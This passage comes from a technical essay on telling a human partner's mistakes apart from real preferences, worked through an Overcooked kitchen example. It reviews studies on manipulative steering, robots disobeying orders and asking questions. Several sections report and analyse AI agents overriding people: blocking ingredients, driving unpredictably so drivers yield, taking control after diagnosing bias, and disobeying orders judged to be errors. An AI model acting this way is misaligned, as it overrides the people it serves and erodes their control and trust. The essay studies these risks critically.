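|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning fallacy | 10 | 6 | 4, by following |
| B: taste for tomatoes | 10 | 16 | 6, by steering |

If p is the probability of explanation B, steering loses 6p on average and following loses 4(1 − p). Steering is better when

6p < 4(1− p), which means p < 0.4

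An agent that is 70% confident in explanation A should steer, because steering has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 2.8 for following. An agent that is only 50% confident should follow. Since the tomato trips never change the agent's confidence, its choice depends entirely on its prior.

The threshold also depends on how strong the taste might be. If tomato soup is worth an extra t points to the partner under explanation B, steering is better when the expected value of the taste, p · t, is less than the 4 points the team loses with tomato soup, or p < 4 / t. The threshold is 0.8 for a taste worth 5 points and 0.2 for a taste worth 20.

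None of this matters to an agent that counts only the team score, because steering raises that score from 6 to 10 under both explanations. If the partner likes tomatoes, they lose 6 in every round while the agent records a gain of 4. Neither the agent nor a designer who judged it by its score could detect the mistake, however much scoring data they had.

### Partners who resist

Steering can also fail. Suppose the partner gives way with probability q, and otherwise keeps adding tomatoes to a pot that already has an onion in it, so the soup is worth 0. Steering is now worth 10q to the partner on average, while following is worth 6 + 10p. Steering is better only when

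p < q − 0.6

If the partner gives way 80% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the agent that is 70% confident in explanation A should follow the partner. An agent that considers only the score would still steer, because the expected score is 8 points for steering and 6 for following. If the partner gives way less than 60% of the time, steering is worse than following by either measure.

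A partner with a planning fallacy has just as much reason to resist as one with a real preference, so resistance doesn't show which one the agent is dealing with. Both think the agent is pushing them from a plan worth 16 to one worth 10. When the agent blocks the tomato dispenser, the partner learns nothing about the length of the walk.

People may also dislike being overruled even when the team does well. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 participants play a game in which a person and an AI agent catch moving targets for a shared score. The "Ignorant" agent planned its route without considering which target the person was after. The "Omit" agent used the same planning method but left the person's targets alone. Of three Omit variants, one kept to the other half of the screen, one went for the least valuable targets, and one waited before acting.

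With at most five targets at once, the team scored highest with the Ignorant agent and nearly as high with Omit. But participants chose the Ignorant agent over the alternative in only 20% of pairings, compared with 65% for Omit. With up to 15 targets, the team scored slightly higher with Omit than with the Ignorant agent, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants still chose the Ignorant agent only 23% of the time.

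Neither the person's score nor the agent's helped predict which agent people preferred. People favoured agents whose scores were close to their own, and in the version with few targets they avoided agents that took targets the person was already chasing. The Ignorant agent wasn't trying to steer anyone, but the result suggests that people who are told to maximise a team score may also want to contribute to it. An agent whose model of the partner contains only the score can't represent this wish, so the wish is an unmodeled reward. Participants received the same payment whatever they chose, so the study doesn't show how many points they would give up for a more considerate partner.

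*Overcooked* players had a similar preference in the second experiment of *Controllable Complementarity*. They could adjust some partners' behaviour, while other partners had hidden settings. They strongly preferred the partners they could control and judged them more predictable and more effective, even when the analysis controlled for score. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 young adults about household robots. Their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously, and they cared more about keeping control when a task seemed riskier. The sample was small, but the result raises the possibility that a partner would object more to an agent serving somebody else's goal than to an agent acting independently.

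The clearest measurement of lost trust comes from a driving study. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly merged into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the car, 20 times per version. One signalled its intentions clearly and tended to yield. Another was deliberately hard to predict, so that drivers would become cautious and let it in. The third switched between the two approaches.

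| Version of the car | Median trust (1 to 7) | Median comfort (1 to 7) | Effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | Gave way less over time |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | Gave way |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Gave way about as much as with the unpredictable car |

Drivers learned to take advantage of the car that yielded, which gave the designers a reason to want influence over them. But people trusted the most influential cars least, and a measure of merging success wouldn't have shown this. The two drivers were competing for the same piece of road, so the results may not carry over to a kitchen where both players want soup. Unpredictability is also only one way to steer a partner, and leaving a plate within reach would probably annoy people less.

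### When steering overrides a partner

Even when a partner gives way, the result can be interpreted in more than one way. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override a person, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. They model this as a switch in the environment. The person follows their usual policy unless the switch is on, in which case they follow a policy that is perfect for some other reward, which the agent chooses.

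In the kitchen, suppose explanation B was true before the agent intervened. The agent then steers the partner so effectively that they always make onion soup. Three explanations fit the partner's behaviour both with and without steering:

| What happened to the partner | What they want while steered | Regret of making onion soup |
|---|---|---|
| They are still rational, and their wishes have changed | Onion soup | 0 |
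| The agent took over their planning, but happened to make them do what they now want | Onion soup | 0 |
| The agent took over their planning, and their wishes are the same as before | Tomato soup | 6 |

A fourth combination, in which the partner is still rational and still wants tomato soup, is impossible because they would then keep making it.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides a person's reward when it puts them in a situation where their policy has high regret by that reward. This definition can separate an informative advert from a manipulative one, because only the second leads people to buy things that are bad for them by their own reward. But the agent has to know which reward to use. If it accepts the first row of the table, it will conclude that its partner has come to like onions and that it has overridden nothing.

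The definition also has no neutral starting point. If explanation A is true, letting the partner make tomato soup has a regret of 4, so failing to correct them also counts as overriding them. This is an odd use of "overriding", and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

They then show why an agent that maximises its estimate of the partner's reward will often want control. Take a rational partner first, whose tomato soup is worth 16. Suppose the agent gives a 1% probability to the idea that people truly want whatever it makes them pursue. It looks for something easy to achieve that would be worth 200 if the partner really wanted it, and that lowers their original reward only from 16 to 15. Steering them towards it has an expected value of

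0.01 · 200 + 0.99 · 15 = 16.85

This is more than 16, so the agent steers the partner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous possible reward outweighs its tiny probability.

With an irrational partner, the agent doesn't need any such improbable idea. Under explanation A, the partner gets 6 when left alone and 10 when the agent takes over, so taking control gains 4 even if the agent is certain of what the partner wants. The more of a person's behaviour an agent attributes to error, the more it expects to gain by replacing their decisions with its own. A wrong diagnosis of bias therefore gives the agent a general reason to take control, beyond causing one bad correction.

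### When a robot should disobey

The same reasoning can sound much more benign. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a helpful robot should sometimes disobey, as when a self-driving car refuses to let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows the reward, while the robot has to infer it from the orders. They define two quantities:

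obedience = probability that the robot's action matches the order

autonomy advantage = average of [R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the reward given all the orders so far, never has a negative advantage on average. This robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If someone usually orders onion soup and occasionally orders a mixed soup by accident, the robot can learn from the usual orders and ignore the slips. When people make more random errors, the robot can improve more on their orders in the long run, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

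Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the "darker side" of this argument, because a robot that disobeys irrational people for their own good would also take control away from them. They agree with Milli and colleagues on what an ideal agent would do. Whether this is good for the person depends on the agent's model being right, and Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when the model is wrong.

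Their robots represent the reward as a weighted sum of features. In simulations with ten features, robots that had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed too little, and their autonomy advantage could become negative. Such a robot can't represent the reason for some orders, so it treats them as errors.

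Suppose the partner in the kitchen orders soups instead of fetching ingredients, with the usual probabilities of 95% for tomato, almost 5% for onion, and close to zero for mixed. One robot's model of the reward includes only points, while another's also includes a taste for tomato soup. Each robot assumes β = 0.5, finds the weights that make the orders most likely, and then makes the soup that is best by those weights.

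| Features in the robot's model | Soup it makes | Orders obeyed | Autonomy advantage under A | Autonomy advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Onion | 5% | +3.8 | −5.7 |
| Points and tomato soup | Tomato | 95% | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The first robot estimates that points matter to the partner only a tenth as much as they really do. It treats the partner as giving orders almost at random, with a slight preference for a higher score, and it overrules nearly every order. This works well if the partner has a planning fallacy and badly if they like tomatoes. The second robot has the richer model that Milli and colleagues recommend. It avoids the large loss if the partner likes tomatoes, but if they have a planning fallacy, it loses all the benefit of correcting them and does slightly worse than a robot that always obeys.

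Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations) and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. They prove that a robot that picks the most likely weights would obey in that case whenever some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. If the robot often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying.

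In their simulations, the test helped robots that lacked features and didn't hurt those that had them all. The points-only robot in the kitchen would fail it almost at once. Tomato soup can never be the best choice by points alone, because a positive weight on points favours onion soup and a negative weight favours mixed soup. After failing the test, the robot would keep obeying, which saves a partner who likes tomatoes from a loss of 5.7 per order. But the same orders would also lead it to obey a partner with a planning fallacy, who would have been better off by 3.8 if the robot had disobeyed. The test can detect that the robot's model doesn't fit, but not whether the model is missing a preference or a bias.

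The guarantees also assume that people make only random errors. A wrong value of β doesn't change what the robot does if it uses the most likely weights, because β only rescales them. But the guarantees don't cover systematic errors such as the planning fallacy, and Milli and colleagues note that real people don't follow the Boltzmann formula. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

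The argument applies less directly to *Overcooked*, where the person doesn't give the agent orders. But an agent that blocks the person's way to the tomatoes is overruling a choice, and it needs the same confidence that the choice was an error.

### Behaviour after steering

After the agent steers its partner, the partner's actions are poor evidence of what they want. Suppose the agent is comparing explanation B with the explanation that the partner wants only points and forecasts them correctly. While free to choose, the partner makes five trips to the tomatoes. Each trip is eight times as likely under explanation B, so together they favour it by more than 30,000 to 1. The agent then blocks the tomato dispenser, and the partner makes four trips for onions.

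A partner who can't reach the tomatoes has to fetch onions under either explanation, so onion trips made while the agent is blocking the way don't favour either one. If the agent forgets that it was in the way, it will treat each of these trips as a free choice, which would be about 19 times as likely if the partner wants only points as under the other explanation. Four such trips are enough to outweigh the five earlier ones and leave the agent favouring the wrong explanation by nearly 4 to 1. The robot that assumed the peanut shopper had seen both packets made the same error, except that here the agent itself removed the option.

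Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that advertising systems may already do this, when they show people manipulative adverts and treat the resulting purchases as evidence that people like the products. According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), robots that adapt to their users can fall into the same loop. The robot's behaviour influences the user, whose response becomes training data that reinforce the robot's initial assumptions. This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate the user. The paper says influence may be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. Showing the partner how long the last tomato soup took could meet these conditions, but standing in front of the dispenser wouldn't.

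An agent can try to correct for its own influence, but this requires another model of the partner. Mun and colleagues have their automated car track both how the driver is currently behaving and what the driver believes about the car. They point out that the driver's actions alone don't uniquely determine these two things. So to check the car's estimates for real drivers, they had to calculate reference values by adding assumptions about how beliefs form and affect driving. The car's model uses some of the same assumptions, so the close match between its estimates and the reference values doesn't show that either is right.

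Following the partner also influences what the partner does. The drivers who met the yielding car became more assertive because it yielded. Similarly, a kitchen partner who sees the agent bring tomatoes every time has a reason to keep bringing them, since an onion would spoil the soup. An agent that has always followed might take this as growing evidence of a taste for tomatoes, when the partner is only adapting to the agent. The trips the partner made before the agent did anything are the least affected by the agent, but they fit both a planning fallacy and a taste for tomatoes.

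## Finding out which explanation is right, and acting when it stays unclear

The agent can't tell a planning fallacy from a taste for tomatoes by watching more tomato trips under the same conditions, so it has to change something. It can change what the partner knows, ask them a question, or play differently itself. Each can produce behaviour that the two explanations predict differently, but only if the agent assumes something about how the partner will react.

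### Telling the partner the scores

Suppose the agent tells the partner that the onion plan scores 10 and the tomato plan only 6. A partner with a planning fallacy wants points, so if they believe this and act on it, they now value the two plans correctly. With β = 0.5, the probability that they fetch tomatoes falls from 0.953 to

1 / (1 + exp(0.5 · (10 − 6))) ≈ 0.119

A partner who likes tomato soup already knew the scores, so their probability stays at 0.953. The next trip is therefore informative:

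| Next trip | Probability under A (planning fallacy) | Probability under B (taste for tomatoes) | Effect on the odds of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0.119 | 0.953 | Multiplied by about 8 |
| Onions | 0.881 | 0.047 | Divided by about 19 |

An agent that gives B a probability of 0.4 has no reason to prefer steering to following. If the partner then fetches tomatoes, the probability of B rises to 0.84 and the agent should follow. If the partner fetches onions, the probability drops to about 0.03.

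But the partner may still commit the planning fallacy after hearing the news. Many people know that their last project ran late and still expect the next one to finish on time. If the partner thinks this round of tomato soup will go faster, they will keep fetching tomatoes 95% of the time under A too, so the trips again favour neither explanation.

The agent can allow for this. Let r be the probability that a partner with a planning fallacy ignores the information for good. Then n tomato trips in a row multiply the odds of B by

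0.953ⁿ / (r · 0.953ⁿ + (1 − r) · 0.119ⁿ)

which can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.5, one trip multiplies the odds by 1.8, and a thousand trips multiply them by no more than 2. An agent that starts at 0.4 can't get past 0.57. An agent that assumes r is zero multiplies the odds by 8 each time, without limit. Its confidence comes almost entirely from the assumption that people believe what it tells them.

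A switch to onions is better evidence, since with r at 0.5 it still favours A by about 10 to 1. This assumes that the partner switched because they had learned something, but people sometimes comply without being convinced. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) is a study of people whose family healthcare robot contradicted their memory of a time. Among participants who blamed human error for the discrepancy, 87% followed the robot's recommendation, but so did 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed its settings. The participants chose their own explanations, so the study doesn't show that the explanation caused the decision. But a kitchen partner could likewise doubt the agent's figures, still like tomatoes, and fetch onions because the agent seemed to want them to.

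In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a similar test on choices between lotteries. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, using payments to encourage careful answers. One typical rule is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

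A later experiment found more violations that people stood by. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), concerns about bias in Nielsen and Rehbeck's design are well founded. For a given rule, about 25% of participants broke it in a way that could be clearly interpreted, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. An agent that treated every departure from a textbook rule as an error would have been wrong about most of these violations.

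### Asking the partner

The agent could simply ask whether the partner wants points or tomato soup. Suppose the question costs 1, perhaps because it interrupts the cooking, and the partner answers truthfully and accurately. Suppose also that steering always works. If p is the probability of B, the three options are worth the following to the partner on average:

| What the agent does | Average worth to the partner |
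|---|---|
| Steers to onion soup | 10 |
| Follows with tomato soup | 6 + 10p |
| Asks, then does what the answer implies | 16p + 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 + 6p |

The agent should ask when p is between 1/6 and 3/4. Below 1/6 it should steer, and above 3/4 it should follow, because it is already confident enough that the answer would rarely change what it does.

The partner's answer is worth most at p = 0.4, where steering and following are each worth 10 and asking is worth 11.4. Even there, a question with a penalty above 2.4 wouldn't be worth asking. If the partner's answer is wrong 30% of the time, a question with a penalty of 1 isn't worth asking at any value of p.

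The agent also has to choose a question that distinguishes the two explanations. "Shall we keep making tomato soup?" doesn't, because a partner with a planning fallacy thinks the tomato plan is worth 16 and will say yes, just like one who loves tomatoes. A better question is whether the partner would still want tomato soup if it scored 4 points less than onion soup. This is about the trade-off itself, so the partner doesn't need to know how long the walk takes, though they do need to be able to predict their own choice.

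People's answers can mislead even when the question is clear. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. If she said it to impress her friends, her behaviour is the better guide to what she wants. But she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation, and then her stated preference is the better guide. An agent that trusts only one of these sources could be confidently wrong.

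Multiplying the two pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem. If the agent's model of how Alice talks or its model of how she acts is wrong, every candidate reward may fit at least one of the sources very badly, and the agent then has no good reason to favor the one that scores highest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent instead become less certain and keep the rewards that lie between the two readings.

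In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice and can choose from $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually picked cheap ones. If the assistant goes by what she says, it books the $9 flight, and if it goes by her past choices, it books the $1 flight. But if a dollar and an hour matter equally to her, the $2 flight is best, and if an hour matters twice as much as a dollar, the $6 flight is best. The assistant should keep all four possibilities open and ask her about the trade-off before it books.

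An agent can check some of what a partner says without asking again. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with agents in text-based worlds whose users correct them, sometimes wrongly. The agent has to decide whether to check the world or ask the speaker. If the kitchen partner says that tomato soup scores more, the agent can look at the scoreboard, but the scoreboard can't show whether the partner enjoys making it. The same paper cites earlier research by Cakmak and Thomaz, who showed that different kinds of robot question burden people to different degrees, so a single figure for that burden, such as the 1 above, is a simplification.

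The agent also can't avoid asking a question by treating silence as consent. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence that people correct a robot more when they have reason to trust it, contrary to its hypothesis. The paper suggests that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. A partner who says nothing while a clumsy agent stands in front of the tomatoes may only be waiting to see what it is trying to do.

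### Varying how the agent plays

An agent that can't ask may still be able to learn from how the partner responds to different behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Their motivating case is a ranger patrol that wants to learn what poachers are after. The follower picks action b with a probability proportional to

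exp(η · Σ μ(a) · r(a, b))

where μ(a) is how often the leader takes action a, r(a, b) is the follower's reward, and η is a known rationality coefficient like β. The sum averages over the leader's actions, so a leader who never changes policy sees only one average of the follower's rewards.

The kitchen shows what this can hide. Let each player bring one kind of ingredient, and let the partner know how often the agent brings tomatoes. With the running example's values for each soup and η = 0.5, the partners bring tomatoes this often:

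| How often the agent brings tomatoes | Partner who wants points and forecasts correctly | Partner who likes tomatoes | Partner with a planning fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half the time | 27% | 82% | 82% |
| Always | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the agent always brings onions, all three partners give way and bring onions too, so however long it watches, it can't find out that one of them would much rather have made tomato soup. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games every fixed policy has this weakness. Even unlimited data from repeating one policy can't guarantee that the leader's later choices will be close to the best.

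Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the leader's policy. After a warm-up period, it estimates the follower's reward from all the responses so far, then picks the policy whose next response should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K further rounds, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In simulated anti-poaching games, the algorithm did about as well as or better than the alternatives, including one that chose policies at random.

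But the last two columns of the table are identical. A partner with a planning fallacy expects 16 from the tomato plan, so they respond to every mixture as a tomato-lover would. The algorithm assumes that the follower chooses by the formula above and that the reward is built from known features, so a false belief about the walk distorts the inferred reward.

The agent would do better to shorten the walk by carrying tomatoes to a counter beside the pot. This could recreate the second kitchen, where both ingredients are equally close and the partner would keep choosing tomatoes only out of preference. As before, this works only if the error is about the walk.

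Experimenting on a partner also reduces the reward. An agent that brings tomatoes at random half the time ruins half the soups whatever the partner does. A partner who likes tomatoes gets about 7.5 per round during this test instead of 16, a much larger loss than the 1 deducted for asking a question. The warm-up period in the algorithm's guarantee can also be very long, since it grows exponentially with η and with the size of the reward weights. The theory covers games with one choice per round, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with many steps, such as *Overcooked*, to later work.

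### Betting on beliefs

Economists faced the problem of separating mistakes from preferences before AI researchers did. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin argued that any behaviour is compatible with any claim about what is good for a person, even if that person is perfectly rational. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody gave her the opportunity. They call the underlying theorem mathematically trivial, much as Armstrong and Mindermann later described theirs.

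*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) is more optimistic about what follows. It proposes finding a situation where people's preferences are obvious, using it to measure their beliefs, and then using those beliefs to interpret choices where the preferences are less clear. Algorithm 1 applies the same logic in its practice kitchens, where the rewards are known.

The main example is a series of fair coin flips. A person can bet on heads, which wins $1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up, or on tails, which wins $1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up. After six heads in a row, she bets on tails. If she cares only about the money, she must believe that tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. After another six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since she thinks tails is due, she evidently prefers blueberries.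 Her choice reveals this preference even though it doesn't make her more likely to get blueberries.

A more careful version measures the exact belief. The person names a number q, and the experimenter draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − x if tails comes up. Otherwise she wins $1 with probability x if heads comes up. If she believes that tails has probability b, betting on tails is better whenever

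b · (1 − x) > (1 − b) · x, which means x < b

so her best answer is q = b. Someone with the gambler's fallacy might name 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails.

The designer of the kitchen game could offer a similar bet on whether a round of nothing but tomato soup will score more than 10 points. A partner who expects 16 will bet yes, and one who knows that it scores 6 will bet no. This can work even where disclosure fails, because a partner who has heard the true scores and still thinks the next round will be quicker reveals that belief through the bet. The designer has to assume that the partner wants to win the bet and that the stake is too small to change how they cook.

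However, bets expose only false beliefs, including those about a person's own future behaviour. Suppose Alice, the naive walker who planned to eat at the vegetarian café, bet on where she would have lunch. She would pick the café and lose. This would show that she mispredicts her own behaviour, but not whether the café or the donut was the better lunch for her.

### Which choices count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is good for people without first working out their true goals. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the decision, the default option, and how the information is presented. These conditions may affect what people choose, but an outside observer doesn't treat them as part of what people get. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses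 the second when the first is available, under any condition that counts.

In the kitchen, whether the screen shows the true scores is an ancillary condition. Leaving random trips aside, the verdict depends on which conditions count:

| Partner | Chooses with scores hidden | Chooses with scores shown | Better option if both conditions count | Better option if only "scores shown" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
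| Planning fallacy, corrected by the scores | Tomato | Onion | No verdict | Onion |
| Planning fallacy that survives | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato |
| Taste for tomatoes | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato |

If choices made under every condition count, the agent gets no guidance about the partner in the first row. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore exclude choices that a person made while misunderstanding their options. They call a choice a mistake if the person made it under such a misunderstanding and chooses differently under better conditions. Their example is American visitors to the UK who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know which side the traffic comes from, and they choose differently when they are paying attention.

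Observers can use evidence other than choices to decide which conditions make a choice unreliable. If a person chose differently when part of the information was in writing, and the room turned out to be too dark to read in, an observer can discount that choice. A simple test of what the person knew may be enough. But the partner in the second row makes no contradicting choice, so by this definition they have made no mistake. The observer would first have to show by some other means, such as a bet, that the partner still misunderstood the options with the scores on the screen. The observer would then have no trustworthy choices to use. For such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who do understand the options, which assumes that those people want the same things as the partner.

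One objection is that excluding a condition is itself a judgement about what is good for people. Bernheim and Rangel largely concede this for choices that change over time. Suppose a partner plans before each round to make onion soup, then grabs tomatoes once it begins. An observer might trust the plan, because the partner made it at a distance from temptation, or the later choice, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't decide between these views. Asking the partner which of their two selves should decide doesn't help either, because the answer is one more choice made at a particular moment. They prefer to count both choices and accept that there is no verdict.

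*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises the practice of treating deviations as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have wanted had they reasoned correctly. The kitchen example makes this reconstruction look easier than it is, because under explanation A the partner wants only points. A real partner may never have considered how many points tomato soup is worth to them, so correcting their planning fallacy wouldn't necessarily reveal an existing answer.

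Even so, the economists' approach makes disagreements easier to locate. If two designers disagree about whether to correct the partner in the first row, they can see that they differ over whether choices made with the scores hidden should count. Most people would probably say those choices shouldn't count. This is a normative assumption, but it is much weaker than assuming a particular bias.

### Doing the least harm when the answer stays unclear

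Several rewards may still fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over those rewards. In their example, a driver called Alice places a value between 0 and 1 on passing each of three kinds of object on a road. A learner has six pieces of evidence about her values and has to estimate how much she would prefer always steering right to always steering left.

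The true difference is 0.39, but the evidence is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner can't tell which direction Alice prefers.

In the kitchen, the unknown is the value t that the partner places on tomato soup beyond its score. The tomato plan scores 4 points less, so steering costs the partner t − 4 if t is above 4, and following costs them 4 − t if it is below. If t could be anything from zero up to some limit, the worst cases are:

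| Largest taste the designer allows | Worst loss from steering | Worst loss from following | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Steering |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | Following |

The agent needs no probabilities for this, which is useful when nobody can defend a prior. But the limit on t influences the decision much as a prior would, and it can't be inferred from the tomato trips. If the designer sets the limit at 6 and the partner's taste is worth 10, the agent will steer and report a worst-case loss of 2 while the partner loses 6. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set.

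Further evidence helps by removing rewards from the set, but the agent doesn't have to narrow the set down to one. If the partner's answers show that t is at least 5, the agent can stop asking, because following is the best choice for every value that remains.

The agent can also combine these methods by telling the partner the true scores and then following whatever they do, without deciding between the explanations. A partner who likes tomatoes gets their 16. A partner with a planning fallacy who believes the scores switches to onions and gets 10. Only a partner whose planning fallacy persists loses anything, and they lose 4, the same as if the agent had followed in silence. If half of the partners with a planning fallacy believe the scores, partners with a planning fallacy lose 2 on average. This is at least as good for the partner as following in silence, apart from the time the message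 takes and the risk that a partner who likes tomatoes reads it as an instruction.

Sometimes the agent has to act before it has any of this evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it should then avoid closing off options. Their rule picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − λ · average of max(Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0)

where the average runs over the candidate rewards R, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The second term measures how much value an action puts out of reach compared with waiting. Suppose B has a probability of 0.4 and the pot is empty. Adding an onion commits the pair to onion soup, which loses 6 if the partner likes tomatoes, or 2.4 on average. Adding a tomato loses 4 if the partner has a planning fallacy, which is also 2.4 on average. Fetching a clean dish loses nothing, because both soups need one, so the agent can do that while the partner decides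 what goes into the pot first.
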